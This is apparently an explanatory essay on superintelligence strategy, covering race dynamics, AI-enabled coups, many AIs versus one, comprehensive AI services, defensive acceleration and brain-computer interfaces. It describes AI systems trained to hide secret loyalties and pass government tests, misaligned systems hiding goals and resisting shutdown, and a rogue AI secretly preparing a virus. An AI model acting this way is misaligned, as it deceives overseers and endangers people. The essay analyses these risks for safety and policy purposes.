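Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing, with all figures here invented. If both are careful or both are hurried, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, but a hurried developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner's AI is aligned 80% of the time, and a hurried winner's 60%. Developer A values its own aligned AI at 100 and a misaligned AI at 0. The last two columns give A's average result if it values B's aligned AI at 20 or at 80.

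| What the developers do | Chance that the winner's AI is misaligned | A's result if B's success is worth 20 | A's result if B's success is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 20% | 48 | 72 |
| A hurries, B is careful | 36% | 51 | 61 |
| A is careful, B hurries | 36% | 26 | 54.4 |
| Both hurry | 40% | 36 | 54 |

If A dreads B's victory and values it at only 20, A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. If B reasons the same way, they both hurry, the chance of misalignment doubles, and each does worse than if both had been careful. If A would be fairly content with B's victory, A does better by being careful, whatever B does, though only slightly better if B hurries. So a race becomes less dangerous when the loser can expect to live well under the winner, and also when safety requires less sacrifice.

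In real rivalries, the dread of falling behind may be extreme. *Superintelligence Strategy*, cited by Rendall and colleagues, compares it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than let a rival get ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan works only if China doesn't attack before the lead becomes decisive and the US government cares about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign of such care in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner is right that a developer with a year's lead can delay longer and still stay ahead than one with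 a week's lead. But if a government gains that year by skipping safety work, the lead only gives it time to do the work it skipped, and it may find a new reason to hurry.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. If they are right, Americans who fear a Chinese rival and call for a race could prompt China to start racing.

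### Aligned to whom?

Engineers often use "aligned" to mean obedient to the developer or user. A superintelligence aligned in this sense would be a disaster for everyone else if its owner wanted to rule them. The argument for a single superintelligence depends on the system being safe for everyone else too, which is a much stronger requirement than obedience.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who orders the army to close parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI more capable than people would remove this protection, even in established democracies, which might let one person seize a country.

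A head of government could do it fairly openly. He would first replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, perhaps because the systems were cheaper and better at the work. He would then insist that the systems follow his orders rather than the law. By the time he gave an illegal order, few people would be in a position to refuse it.

The head of an AI company would need more secrecy. She could train a system to behave normally while remaining loyal to her, and have it help train its successors to be loyal to her too. Governments would test the systems, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of military robots. Once enough robots were in service, they could seize power for her.

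A small group could also take power without hiding anything inside the AI, by keeping the best systems to itself. If the leading project were far ahead, a few senior people could use its AI to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and persuade the public. Each success would give them more influence over the people supposed to supervise them. Outsiders with older systems might not understand what was happening until it was too late to resist.

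The result might be tyranny without extinction. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's work or consent could still keep people alive, out of affection, vanity or indifference. Better technical alignment does not reduce this danger, and a perfectly obedient AI would make it worse, because it would help carry out a coup if the people controlling it ordered one.

The coup would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to remove the officials, auditors and soldiers who could have stopped the AI, and then trust it with the weapons. If they had misjudged its goals, few obstacles to an AI takeover would remain. A higher risk of human takeover can therefore also mean a higher risk of AI takeover.

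### Oversight, shared values and treaties

Supporters of a good singleton can reply that a single system need not be controlled by one person. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, test systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties so that a company's chief executive is not the only person who can use them. The testing also helps against misaligned AI, because an auditor looking for a loyalty to the chief executive might find a hidden goal that nobody intended. But oversight has to be in place early, because once a system can overpower its overseers, they keep their authority only if the system or its owner respects it.

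Another answer is to give the AI goals that serve everyone. Bostrom says that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Yudkowsky once proposed a more ambitious approach called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act where those wishes agreed. The developers would not have to write a final moral code, but they would still choose whose wishes counted and how to settle conflicts between them. A legitimate process also offers little protection if the developers can ignore its result. An elected body would be easier to understand and correct, though only if the AI continued to obey elections that went against it.

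States could also form the singleton by treaty before anyone had a decisive lead. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than one that resulted from a single group's victory. A treaty could also make the race less dangerous. In the invented example, Developer A stopped wanting to hurry when the value it placed on B's success rose from 20 to 80, and a credible promise to share power and wealth would raise that value.

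Bostrom thinks that support for a singleton might grow after a catastrophe, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. That would not help if the first catastrophe killed everyone.

Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly, modelled on the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans for atomic energy after the Second World War. Those plans failed, and the AI versions would face some of the same obstacles. States would have to accept close monitoring, and better algorithms might eventually let someone build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could succeed even if everything else failed. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States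 similarly told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The cost of keeping developers level

The obvious protection against a coup is to keep several developers' AI about equally capable. If three companies have equally capable AI, none has exclusive access to the best systems, and each can examine what the others sell. A government can buy its military AI from more than one supplier, so a secret loyalty in one company's product doesn't extend to the whole army.

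Dividing development among three competing companies makes an AI takeover harder to prevent. With competitors close behind, no company can stop for six months to investigate a worrying test result without falling behind. A mistake at any of the three could release a dangerous system, and the more cautious companies are under pressure to move as fast as the least cautious one. A single project with a long lead could afford to stop, but its leaders would also have the private access that makes a coup possible. People who worry more about misaligned AI than about tyranny therefore have a reason to prefer one project over several.

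This conflict is partly resolved if one project builds the most dangerous systems but many parties control it. Governments could centralise training while giving courts, legislatures and foreign partners their own access to the results and a veto over how the project uses them. The project would keep the time that a lead provides, and a few people could not decide alone how to use it. But many vetoes would slow the response to an emergency, and a quick response is needed according to the vulnerable world argument. To act within hours, the project must let someone order the response, and that person could also order a coup.

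## The case for many AI systems instead of one

If several groups have AI of similar power, nobody can take over the world just by seizing control of one project. In their 2023 draft *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another reason to want many superintelligences, which applies even when no human controls any of them. They suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. They use "AGI" for systems that plan, seek power and improve themselves, so they expect any that survive to become superintelligent eventually.

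In this example, each AI system has a 10% chance of being friendly to humanity. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with many systems, because it could count on some of them as powerful advocates.

If only a tenth of a large population of AI systems were aligned, the aligned systems would be in a weaker position than a lone aligned superintelligence, which would have no opponents. They would face nine misaligned systems for each aligned one. Whether many systems would be safer than one therefore depends on what an aligned minority could do for us.

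### How many aligned AIs would be enough?

Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one is aligned. If one aligned AI is enough to protect people, ten AIs are far safer than a single dominant AI with the same 10% chance of being aligned. If it takes two, the chance of having enough falls to 26%, which is still better than 10%. If it takes three, the chance is only 7%, and people would be safer with the single AI.

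A larger population of AIs does not necessarily help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal to the law of large numbers, which implies that the aligned share will get closer to 10% as the population grows. With a hundred independent AIs, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned, but only a 0.2% chance that at least twenty are. Whether a population that large helps therefore depends on what share of the AIs people need on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity might survive with a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but they do not estimate how large it would have to be.

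The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. AI developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and train similar networks on similar data. If one of them finds a method that reliably aligns an AI, the others will probably copy it. If the problem is too hard for one, it is probably too hard for all. The 10% would then mostly reflect our uncertainty about how hard alignment is, and building more AIs would not make alignment easier.

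Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each AI has a 91% chance of being aligned, and a 90% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 1% chance. Each AI's overall chance of being aligned is still 10%, but the ten outcomes are now strongly correlated.

| How the outcomes of ten AIs are related | At least one is aligned | At least three are aligned |
|---|---|---|
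| Independent | 65% | 7% |
| Alignment is easy for everyone or hard for everyone | 19% | 10% |
| All ten share one outcome | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, having ten AIs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is aligned by 9 percentage points, compared with 55 points if each AI's alignment were independent of the others'. In the right-hand column, where people need three aligned AIs, independence slightly lowers their chances, because several unlikely successes would have to happen separately.

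Developers could try to make the outcomes more independent by using different training methods. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a more varied population would also be harder to align, since a strategy that worked on one kind of system might fail on another. Whether the variety is worth the added difficulty again depends on how many aligned AIs are enough. Even if variety cut each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 4%, ten independent AIs would have a 34% chance of including at least one aligned AI, compared with 19% in the table, but the chance of including three would be well under 1%.

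Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AGIs to one once at least one power-seeking AGI exists, so someone could share that preference and still want there to be none. They do not simply recommend building more AGIs. More projects make humanity less likely to decide never to build such systems, and leave more of them to find and disable if they become dangerous.

### Influence through coalitions

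People might keep some influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state, which can often get its way by joining a group of larger ones. In the units of the earlier table, ten AIs have 100 units of capability each and humans together have 10. If the AIs split five against five, human support would give one side 510 units to the other's 500, so both sides would have a reason to offer people good terms.

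If ten AIs split six to four, human support would not change the outcome. If each AI chose its side by tossing a coin, they would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Humanity therefore could not rely on casting the deciding vote, especially if the AIs could exclude humans from the negotiations.

An AI might also protect people without caring about them. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu Jialin suggests that one AI could block another's attempt to exterminate humanity if it thought its rival would gain more from our extinction. AIs might also be too busy with one another to deal with people, who could use the time to recover some strength. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman catches both. This is possible, but rivalry could just as easily make people a target. If one AI depended on human workers to run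 its power stations, its enemies would have a reason to kill them.

Small states usually matter to an alliance because they have something its members want. Iceland has no army, but its position in the North Atlantic made it valuable to NATO during the Cold War. Humans would have a lot to offer at first, since they own the data centres and do much of the physical work that keeps them running. They would have less to offer once machines could do that work, so the coalition argument is much stronger for the first years of superintelligence than for the long run.

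Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main worry about their own view is that humanity could die as a "civilian casualty" of persistent war between AIs. They concede that the one-time risk of a single winner might then be safer. For a rough estimate, suppose one aligned AI out of ten can protect people from deliberate attack, which gives them the earlier 65% chance of survival, but fighting between AIs has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone anyway. The chance of surviving a century is then 24%, still more than twice the 10% chance with a single AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance falls to 9%, slightly worse than with a single AI.

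### Spare parts and weak links

People who disagree about distributing AI often disagree about whether adding systems is like adding a second engine to an airliner, which makes it safer because the plane can fly on one, or like adding links to a chain, which makes it weaker because the chain fails if any link breaks.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a single aligned system as a single point of failure. If its alignment is subtly wrong, or if the world changes in ways its training did not cover, no other system can notice or resist. The internet, immune systems and ecosystems are more resilient because they have many parts. The paper also considers the opposite view, that decentralising AI would multiply the points of failure and make oversight harder. It favours deliberate arrangements, such as reputation systems and shared protocols, to make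 AI systems cooperate, and doesn't assume that market competition would do so.

Whether adding more AI systems makes humanity safer depends on how much harm one misaligned system could do before the others stopped it. Suppose each AI independently has a 90% chance of being aligned. The chance that ten such AIs are all aligned is only about 35%. If one misaligned AI could kill everyone despite the other nine, having ten would be much more dangerous than having one.

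*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes how one rogue superintelligence might defeat several friendly ones. It could secretly prepare a lethal, highly contagious virus and then release it. The friendly systems might design a vaccine almost at once, but people would still have to wait for clinical trials and mass production. In the meantime, the attacker could release more viruses, so the defenders could lose even if they were just as intelligent.

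The example is a good argument against the claim that equal numbers or equal intelligence guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that attackers have the advantage in general. The friendly AIs might catch the rogue AI while it was ordering materials, and the rogue would have to hide its plans from systems as capable as itself.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises a similar worry. It conjectures that some conflict is inevitable if even one of several AGIs has no incentive to prefer peace to seizing power, though a failed attempt to seize power would count as conflict. The paper also points out that people could create an incentive for conflict themselves. An AI that did not aim to challenge humanity as a whole might still receive conflicting orders from rival governments, or an offer of power from one of them.

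Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a world with many advanced systems would probably also have much better ways of detecting and containing dangerous behaviour. Some of the AI that helped with this could be specialised or have no long-term goals, so people could get help without first finding a benevolent superintelligence. Carlsmith still thinks that many misaligned systems could together disempower humanity. Competition among those systems would not protect people who had no part in it.

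### Room to try again

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Supporters of distribution reply that this is true only if the first superintelligence can defeat everyone else. If it can't, people can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Later systems would probably be more capable too, so a misaligned early one would not remain the most capable for long.

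Developers of language models have worked this way so far. If someone in 2015 had asked safety researchers to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, they would hardly have known where to begin.

Several attempts can make at least one success likely even when the first will probably fail. Suppose developers have a 10% chance of aligning their first superintelligence, and what they learn raises the chance to 20% for the second, 30% for the third and 40% for the fourth. Their chance of aligning at least one of the four is about 70%.

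Engineers can inspect a collapsed bridge, but a misaligned superintelligence may keep running and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. If each failed system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before the next attempt, the chance of eventually succeeding drops from 70% to 49%. That is still much higher than 10%, provided the later attempts really are better than the first. Developers might learn nothing, or the wrong lesson, from a system that hid its real goals.

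A population of AIs would also reach a point when, for the first time, all of them together could overpower humanity, even if each system was too weak to do it alone. Having many systems avoids Yudkowsky and Soares's problem only if they don't all turn against people at once.

If no developer could win outright, each would have less reason to hurry, as in the invented race between two developers. A developer that came second would lose customers, but it wouldn't have to live under its rival's superintelligence for ever. This depends on developers believing that the balance will last. If they think the first superintelligence will dominate, they will race even if they are wrong. A close race does at least make dominance less likely, because the leader has less time to use its advantage before the others catch up.

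### Services instead of agents

These arguments concern how many AIs there should be, and assume that each is an agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests that superintelligent abilities need not belong to such agents. His alternative, *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS), is a large collection of AI systems that each perform particular tasks, with people deciding what they want done.

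Slides from one of his talks, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), set out the reasoning as a series of questions. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks. Because AI can automate tasks, it can gradually automate the development of more AI. This would lead to recursive improvement across a whole industry, without any one system rewriting itself. Eventually there would be a service for almost anything people wanted, and a service that developed new ones when they wanted something else, so the collection would be as flexible as an AGI without containing one.

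A city that needed a bridge, for example, could use one service to produce designs, a second to look for faults in them and a third to estimate the costs. Officials would choose a design and order the work. The design service might be far better than any human engineer, but its job would end when it delivered the drawings. It would not need the city's money or control of the electricity supply.

If this worked, it would undercut the part of the argument for extinction that concerns goals. Drexler's example, like Sienicki and Sienicki's, is translation, which a machine could do at a superhuman level without having the goal of changing the world. He also thinks people could buy competing services and use some to check the work of others. He expects little commercial pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, since fast, expert advice would give businesses most of the benefit.

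Drexler acknowledges that services could help bad actors, or help someone build the sort of dangerous agent that CAIS is supposed to make unnecessary. He says the conditions for keeping agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services need more study.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. One difficulty is that people want agents. An investor who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an AI that could earn it without supervision, even if Drexler is right that a factory gets all it needs from separate services. Owners who insisted on approving every step might lose out to competitors who let their AI act alone.

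Technology since 2019 has only partly followed the path Drexler described. Developers now train single large models that can translate, write software and plan a project. But companies also divide work among several models and restrict what each can access. CAIS seems more useful as a way to organise powerful AI than as a prediction that it will develop safely on its own.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers a more recent version of the idea, describing AGI as a possible "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Because knowledge is spread around and computing power is scarce, sending each job to a suitable specialist may be cheaper than running one enormous model for everything. People would direct the work and verify the results. Unlike the specialists in Drexler's picture, these are agents that communicate and plan together, and the group may achieve things that none of its members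 could. Such a group might reach general intelligence without any developer intending to build it, and a safety test that examined each agent separately could miss this.

### Defensive acceleration

The virus example suggests another approach, which is to make the world harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called this *defensive acceleration* in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants inventors to develop protective technologies faster, especially those that work without a central authority. These include sturdier infrastructure, protection from disease, better computer security and tools for judging whether information is true. He admires Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped its people govern themselves.

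Air filters are a good example because they work even against a virus that nobody has identified. If each infected person passes a virus to three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air halves the number of people each patient infects, the tenth round has about 58. Friendly AIs and human doctors would then have much longer to test and manufacture a vaccine. Filters can't stop an attacker from trying again, but each attempt would do less damage.

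Buterin's approach is also an answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He would prefer to make dangerous technologies less destructive, so that nobody needs the power to stop them everywhere. This is more attractive where it works, because a defense such as an air filter doesn't give anyone power over other people. It offers much less protection against a weapon as easy to make as the glass and metal bomb Bostrom imagines. It also wouldn't do much to stop an AI that gained power legally by making itself useful to politicians.

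Defences also take years to build. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before they were ready. He would begin by making the people who develop, deploy and use AI liable for harm. As a fallback, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. The authorisation would cover all such chips or none, so no country could shut down its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

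That last feature makes the brake hard to use as a weapon. But it is still a global brake, and states would have to agree to install it. Buterin's willingness to consider one suggests that even a strong supporter of decentralisation doubts local defences would be ready in time.

### Open development and personal superintelligence

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, wants to decentralise the development of AI as well as its use. In 2017, he co-founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace where developers can offer AI services and one program can pay another to do part of a job. Goertzel hopes that general intelligence will emerge from networks like this, which no company or government owns. Many more people could then influence what the AI is like, and no one could take control of it by seizing a single headquarters.

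A simpler form of openness is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, study it and change it. Outside researchers can find faults that the developer missed, and the developer can't withdraw the model from people who rely on it. Openness therefore protects people from whoever would otherwise control the AI, but it also gives everyone else more power to do harm. Nobody can withdraw the model from a terrorist, or repair every copy when a dangerous flaw is found.

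Letting many people download a model also creates less independence than the number of users suggests. If a million people make small changes to the same model, their versions may all inherit the same hidden fault. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, those versions would then count as something closer to one draw than to a million.

Large AI companies have also promised to distribute superintelligence widely. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, to help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. A month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

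Personal AI assistants would make ordinary people more capable, and they would raise the human share of capability if they served their users. But an assistant that runs on a company's servers serves its user only while the company allows it. The company can change the assistant's behaviour overnight, and so could a government or an intruder who took control of the company. Even if two billion people each had a superintelligence that knew them well and argued for their interests, a single update could turn all of those systems against their users.

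Giving people the weights would prevent that, but Zuckerberg also said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. A company has more reason to keep a model on its own servers if the model is more powerful, and the model's users would also have more to lose if the company turned against them.

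## The case for joining human minds to machines to keep pace

Even if everyone had a superintelligent assistant that no company could tamper with, the assistant would do most of the thinking, and its owner might do little more than agree. This worries Buterin almost as much as extinction does. In *My techno-optimism*, he doubts that a balance between many superintelligences would last, and he thinks even a stable one could leave people living as pets. He would rather people became part of the superintelligence.

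His argument has three steps:

1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with a few computers.
2. A superintelligence could think a thousand times faster than people, and no group of people using tools with their hands could hold its own against it.
3. People who want a say in the future therefore need to join their own thinking to the machines.

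Buterin would start with software that keeps people involved. Many image generators take one instruction and do the rest, but an artist and an AI could pass a draft back and forth. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and could shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically and eventually run their minds as software. Buterin also expects this path to be safer, because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand the planning to an AI, and the AI then has fewer chances to do something nobody wanted.

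Elon Musk has a narrower reason for merging. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) quote him as saying that the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to let people live in symbiosis with AI. He thinks people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow to keep up with their thoughts.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and machines should become one team. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and thinks it has already begun because, he says, phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He counts close friendship with a chatbot as a possible form of merging.

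These examples do little to support Altman's case. A feed that determines how people feel gives its owner power over them without making them more capable. A person and a machine can also want different things even when they are physically connected. His argument works only if merging gives people and machines the same goals, and neither electrodes nor friendship with a machine guarantees that.

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the engineer Trent McConaghy calls for "bci/acc", a push to speed up work on these interfaces. He wants people to become superintelligent too, so that they can survive and help reshape the cosmos.

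### What an interface would have to do

An interface reads from the brain by recording the activity of neurons, usually through electrodes. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which intentions, and a computer then carries out the intended command. For example, a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. An interface writes to the brain by stimulating neurons so that the person sees or feels something. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites an experiment in which sending touch signals into the brain improved control of a robotic arm.

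In these cases, the device replaces a damaged connection, and the brain can already use the signals it carries. Improving someone's thinking is a different problem. Suppose a chemist wonders whether a new molecule would be stable. An implant would have to recognise her question, send it to an AI and write the answer into her brain in a form she could understand. Nobody knows how to do the last step. Until someone does, she would have to read the answer on a screen or listen to it, and neither requires surgery.

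Altman may not want the last step anyway. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and said that perhaps he wanted the link to be "read-only". A read-only link would save him typing but wouldn't make him better at judging the reply.

Writing information to the brain is difficult even when the content is simple. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on implants that stimulate the retina, every patient was still legally blind. Skills would be even harder to transfer. Jiang points out that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and senses, so stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts and abstract ideas directly, which would matter far more for keeping pace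 with AI than skills like piano playing.

### Interfaces in 2026

Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot inserts into the surface of the brain. By January 2026, the company said it had 21 people in its trials.

Engineers measure the speed of such devices in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor, while its own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. People do much worse with devices that aren't implanted. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 experiment with a headband device, found that people were more than ten times as fast with a mouse as with the headband.

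| How a person sends information | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Brainfingers headband, pointing at targets | 0.3–0.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting, 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech, 62 words a minute | about 5 |
| Mouse, in the same test as the headband | 4.8–6.4 |
| Neuralink's first patient, moving a cursor | 8 |
| Expert typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
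| Speaking English to an audience, 160 words a minute | 13 |

The figures for handwriting, speech and typing follow Zheng and Meister, who count about 1 bit per character because English is so predictable. Pointing tests use a different formula, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, every brain-reading device in the table is slower than an expert typist. These devices can greatly help someone who cannot move or speak, but most healthy people would communicate more slowly if they switched to one.

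Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, hopes to do better without putting electrodes into the brain. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI announced in January that it would help fund the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that the first round raised $252 million. Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* page says the company will connect with neurons through molecules and send signals by ultrasound. eWeek reports that Mikhail Shapiro, another founder, has argued that adding genes to make cells respond to ultrasound is easier than inserting electrodes.

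Two more of the founders had already worked on ultrasound interfaces at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that Forest's devices can image much deeper parts of the brain than electrode implants reach. But ultrasound usually detects changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by about a second. Merge's molecules would have to overcome that delay for the device to be fast. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an unsigned database entry, lists the device as pre-clinical, with no published human data. It is far too early to know whether this approach will be faster than a keyboard.

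### Is thought itself the bottleneck?

Musk assumes that his brain produces more than his fingers can send. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. They count only differences that affect the task. For an expert typist, the calculation is:

**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

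Pressing a key harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests are better evidence against Musk than typing, because slow fingers might be what limits a typist. A competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder took in the starting arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. Solving it took only slightly longer than studying it, but would have taken much longer if hands were the main obstacle. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

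The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's results range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. They also list speech at 39 and listening to English at about 13. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites similar figures and explains that the higher one measures the information in the sounds of speech and the lower one the information in the words. If people thought at 50 bits per second and typed at 10, a perfect interface could make them up to five times as fast. That would be very useful, but it would not bring them close to a machine that thinks a thousand times faster.

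*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection to the estimate by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who say the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most neurons. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that Sauerbrei expected a "vastly higher bit rate" if the estimate included the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. On conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei found the argument for the limit "pretty airtight". His objection matters for controlling a robotic body. It does little for Musk's aim of telling an AI what he thinks, because sending the AI signals about balance would not help a person judge a plan.

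*Living Together* (2017) interprets the same slowness in the opposite way. It guesses that the brain performs about 10^18 operations per second but communicates only about 100 bits per second. That ratio of 10^16, compared with about 10 for a computer, makes human intelligence look powerful but barely able to communicate its results. But the brain spends much of its effort turning sights and sounds into a few decisions, so those operations are not finished thoughts waiting to be communicated. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though they don't have to say them aloud.

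Jiang is more cautious than Zheng and Meister. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster stream of inner thought might exist. Jiang still expects the benefits of extra electrodes to diminish, because much of what a better device could read is not what the person means to express. It might pick up a word they have decided to suppress or a movement they are about to cancel. Only the person can confirm which signals they endorse, and that takes time.

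Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that people decide slowly but still wants devices that record a great deal of data. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph even though a number plate contains only a few characters. He also argues that patients care about experience, since telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. Angle has a commercial interest in such devices. His arguments are good reasons to build them for patients, but not to think that healthy people could keep up with a superintelligence.

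Suppose someone works with an AI in rounds of 20 seconds, spending 5 seconds typing a request, 1 second waiting, 4 seconds reading the reply and 10 seconds deciding what to do. A perfect interface that removed the typing and reading would cut each round to 11 seconds, making the person less than twice as fast. A rival who let the AI decide might finish a round in a second or two. Buterin's figure of milliseconds is for the connection alone and leaves out the time the person spends deciding.

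A slow person can still have power. At 10 bits per second, someone can choose among about a thousand options every second. A general can start an attack with one word, but has to know whether to say it. If an AI writes plans a thousand times faster than a person can read them, that person can check at most one page in a thousand. An implant would help only if it made understanding faster, and no existing device does.

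### Running a mind as software

Whole brain emulation, the last item on Buterin's list, could solve the problem of speed. An emulated mind that ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain might still make 10 bits' worth of choices per second of its own time, but that would be 10,000 bits per second of ours. People could also copy it as easily as any other program.

To emulate a brain, researchers would probably preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show every connection. Software would trace each neuron through the slices. Researchers would then work out how strongly each connection acts, how each cell responds and how both change with experience. Finally, they would run the result on a computer and give it a body, real or simulated. A fast emulation would probably need a simulated body and surroundings that ran just as fast, because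 the physical world would seem almost frozen to it.

Getting the strength of every connection out of a human brain would be much harder than storing the data. Zheng and Meister estimate that the data would take up about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing roughly half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly, and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

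A wiring diagram alone is also not enough to emulate a mind. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the fly map to build a simple computer model of the whole brain. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help a fly to start feeding. But it used the same simple rule for every neuron and left out learning. Nobody has reproduced the full behaviour of the roundworm either, though its wiring was published about forty years ago. An emulation of a person would also need that person's memories and character, so it seems very unlikely to arrive soon unless AI does much of the research.

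Buterin likes the idea that uploaded people could protect themselves by keeping backups. This assumes a copy of someone is still that person. People who reject that assumption would see uploading as a way to create a human-like successor, and might not think they had survived.

Research on emulation could also make the original problem worse. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that it might lead to brain-inspired AI first, since engineers can borrow a principle from the brain long before they can copy a whole brain. They have already done this with image-recognition programs, which use the same small set of connections across the whole picture, an arrangement that Zheng and Meister trace to the visual system. If neuroscientists discovered how people learn so much from a few examples, AI companies could use the method at once, while emulation might still be decades away.

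This danger matters less if AI companies can reach superintelligence without help from neuroscience. But in that case, emulation will probably arrive too late to help people keep up.

### What would the human part do?

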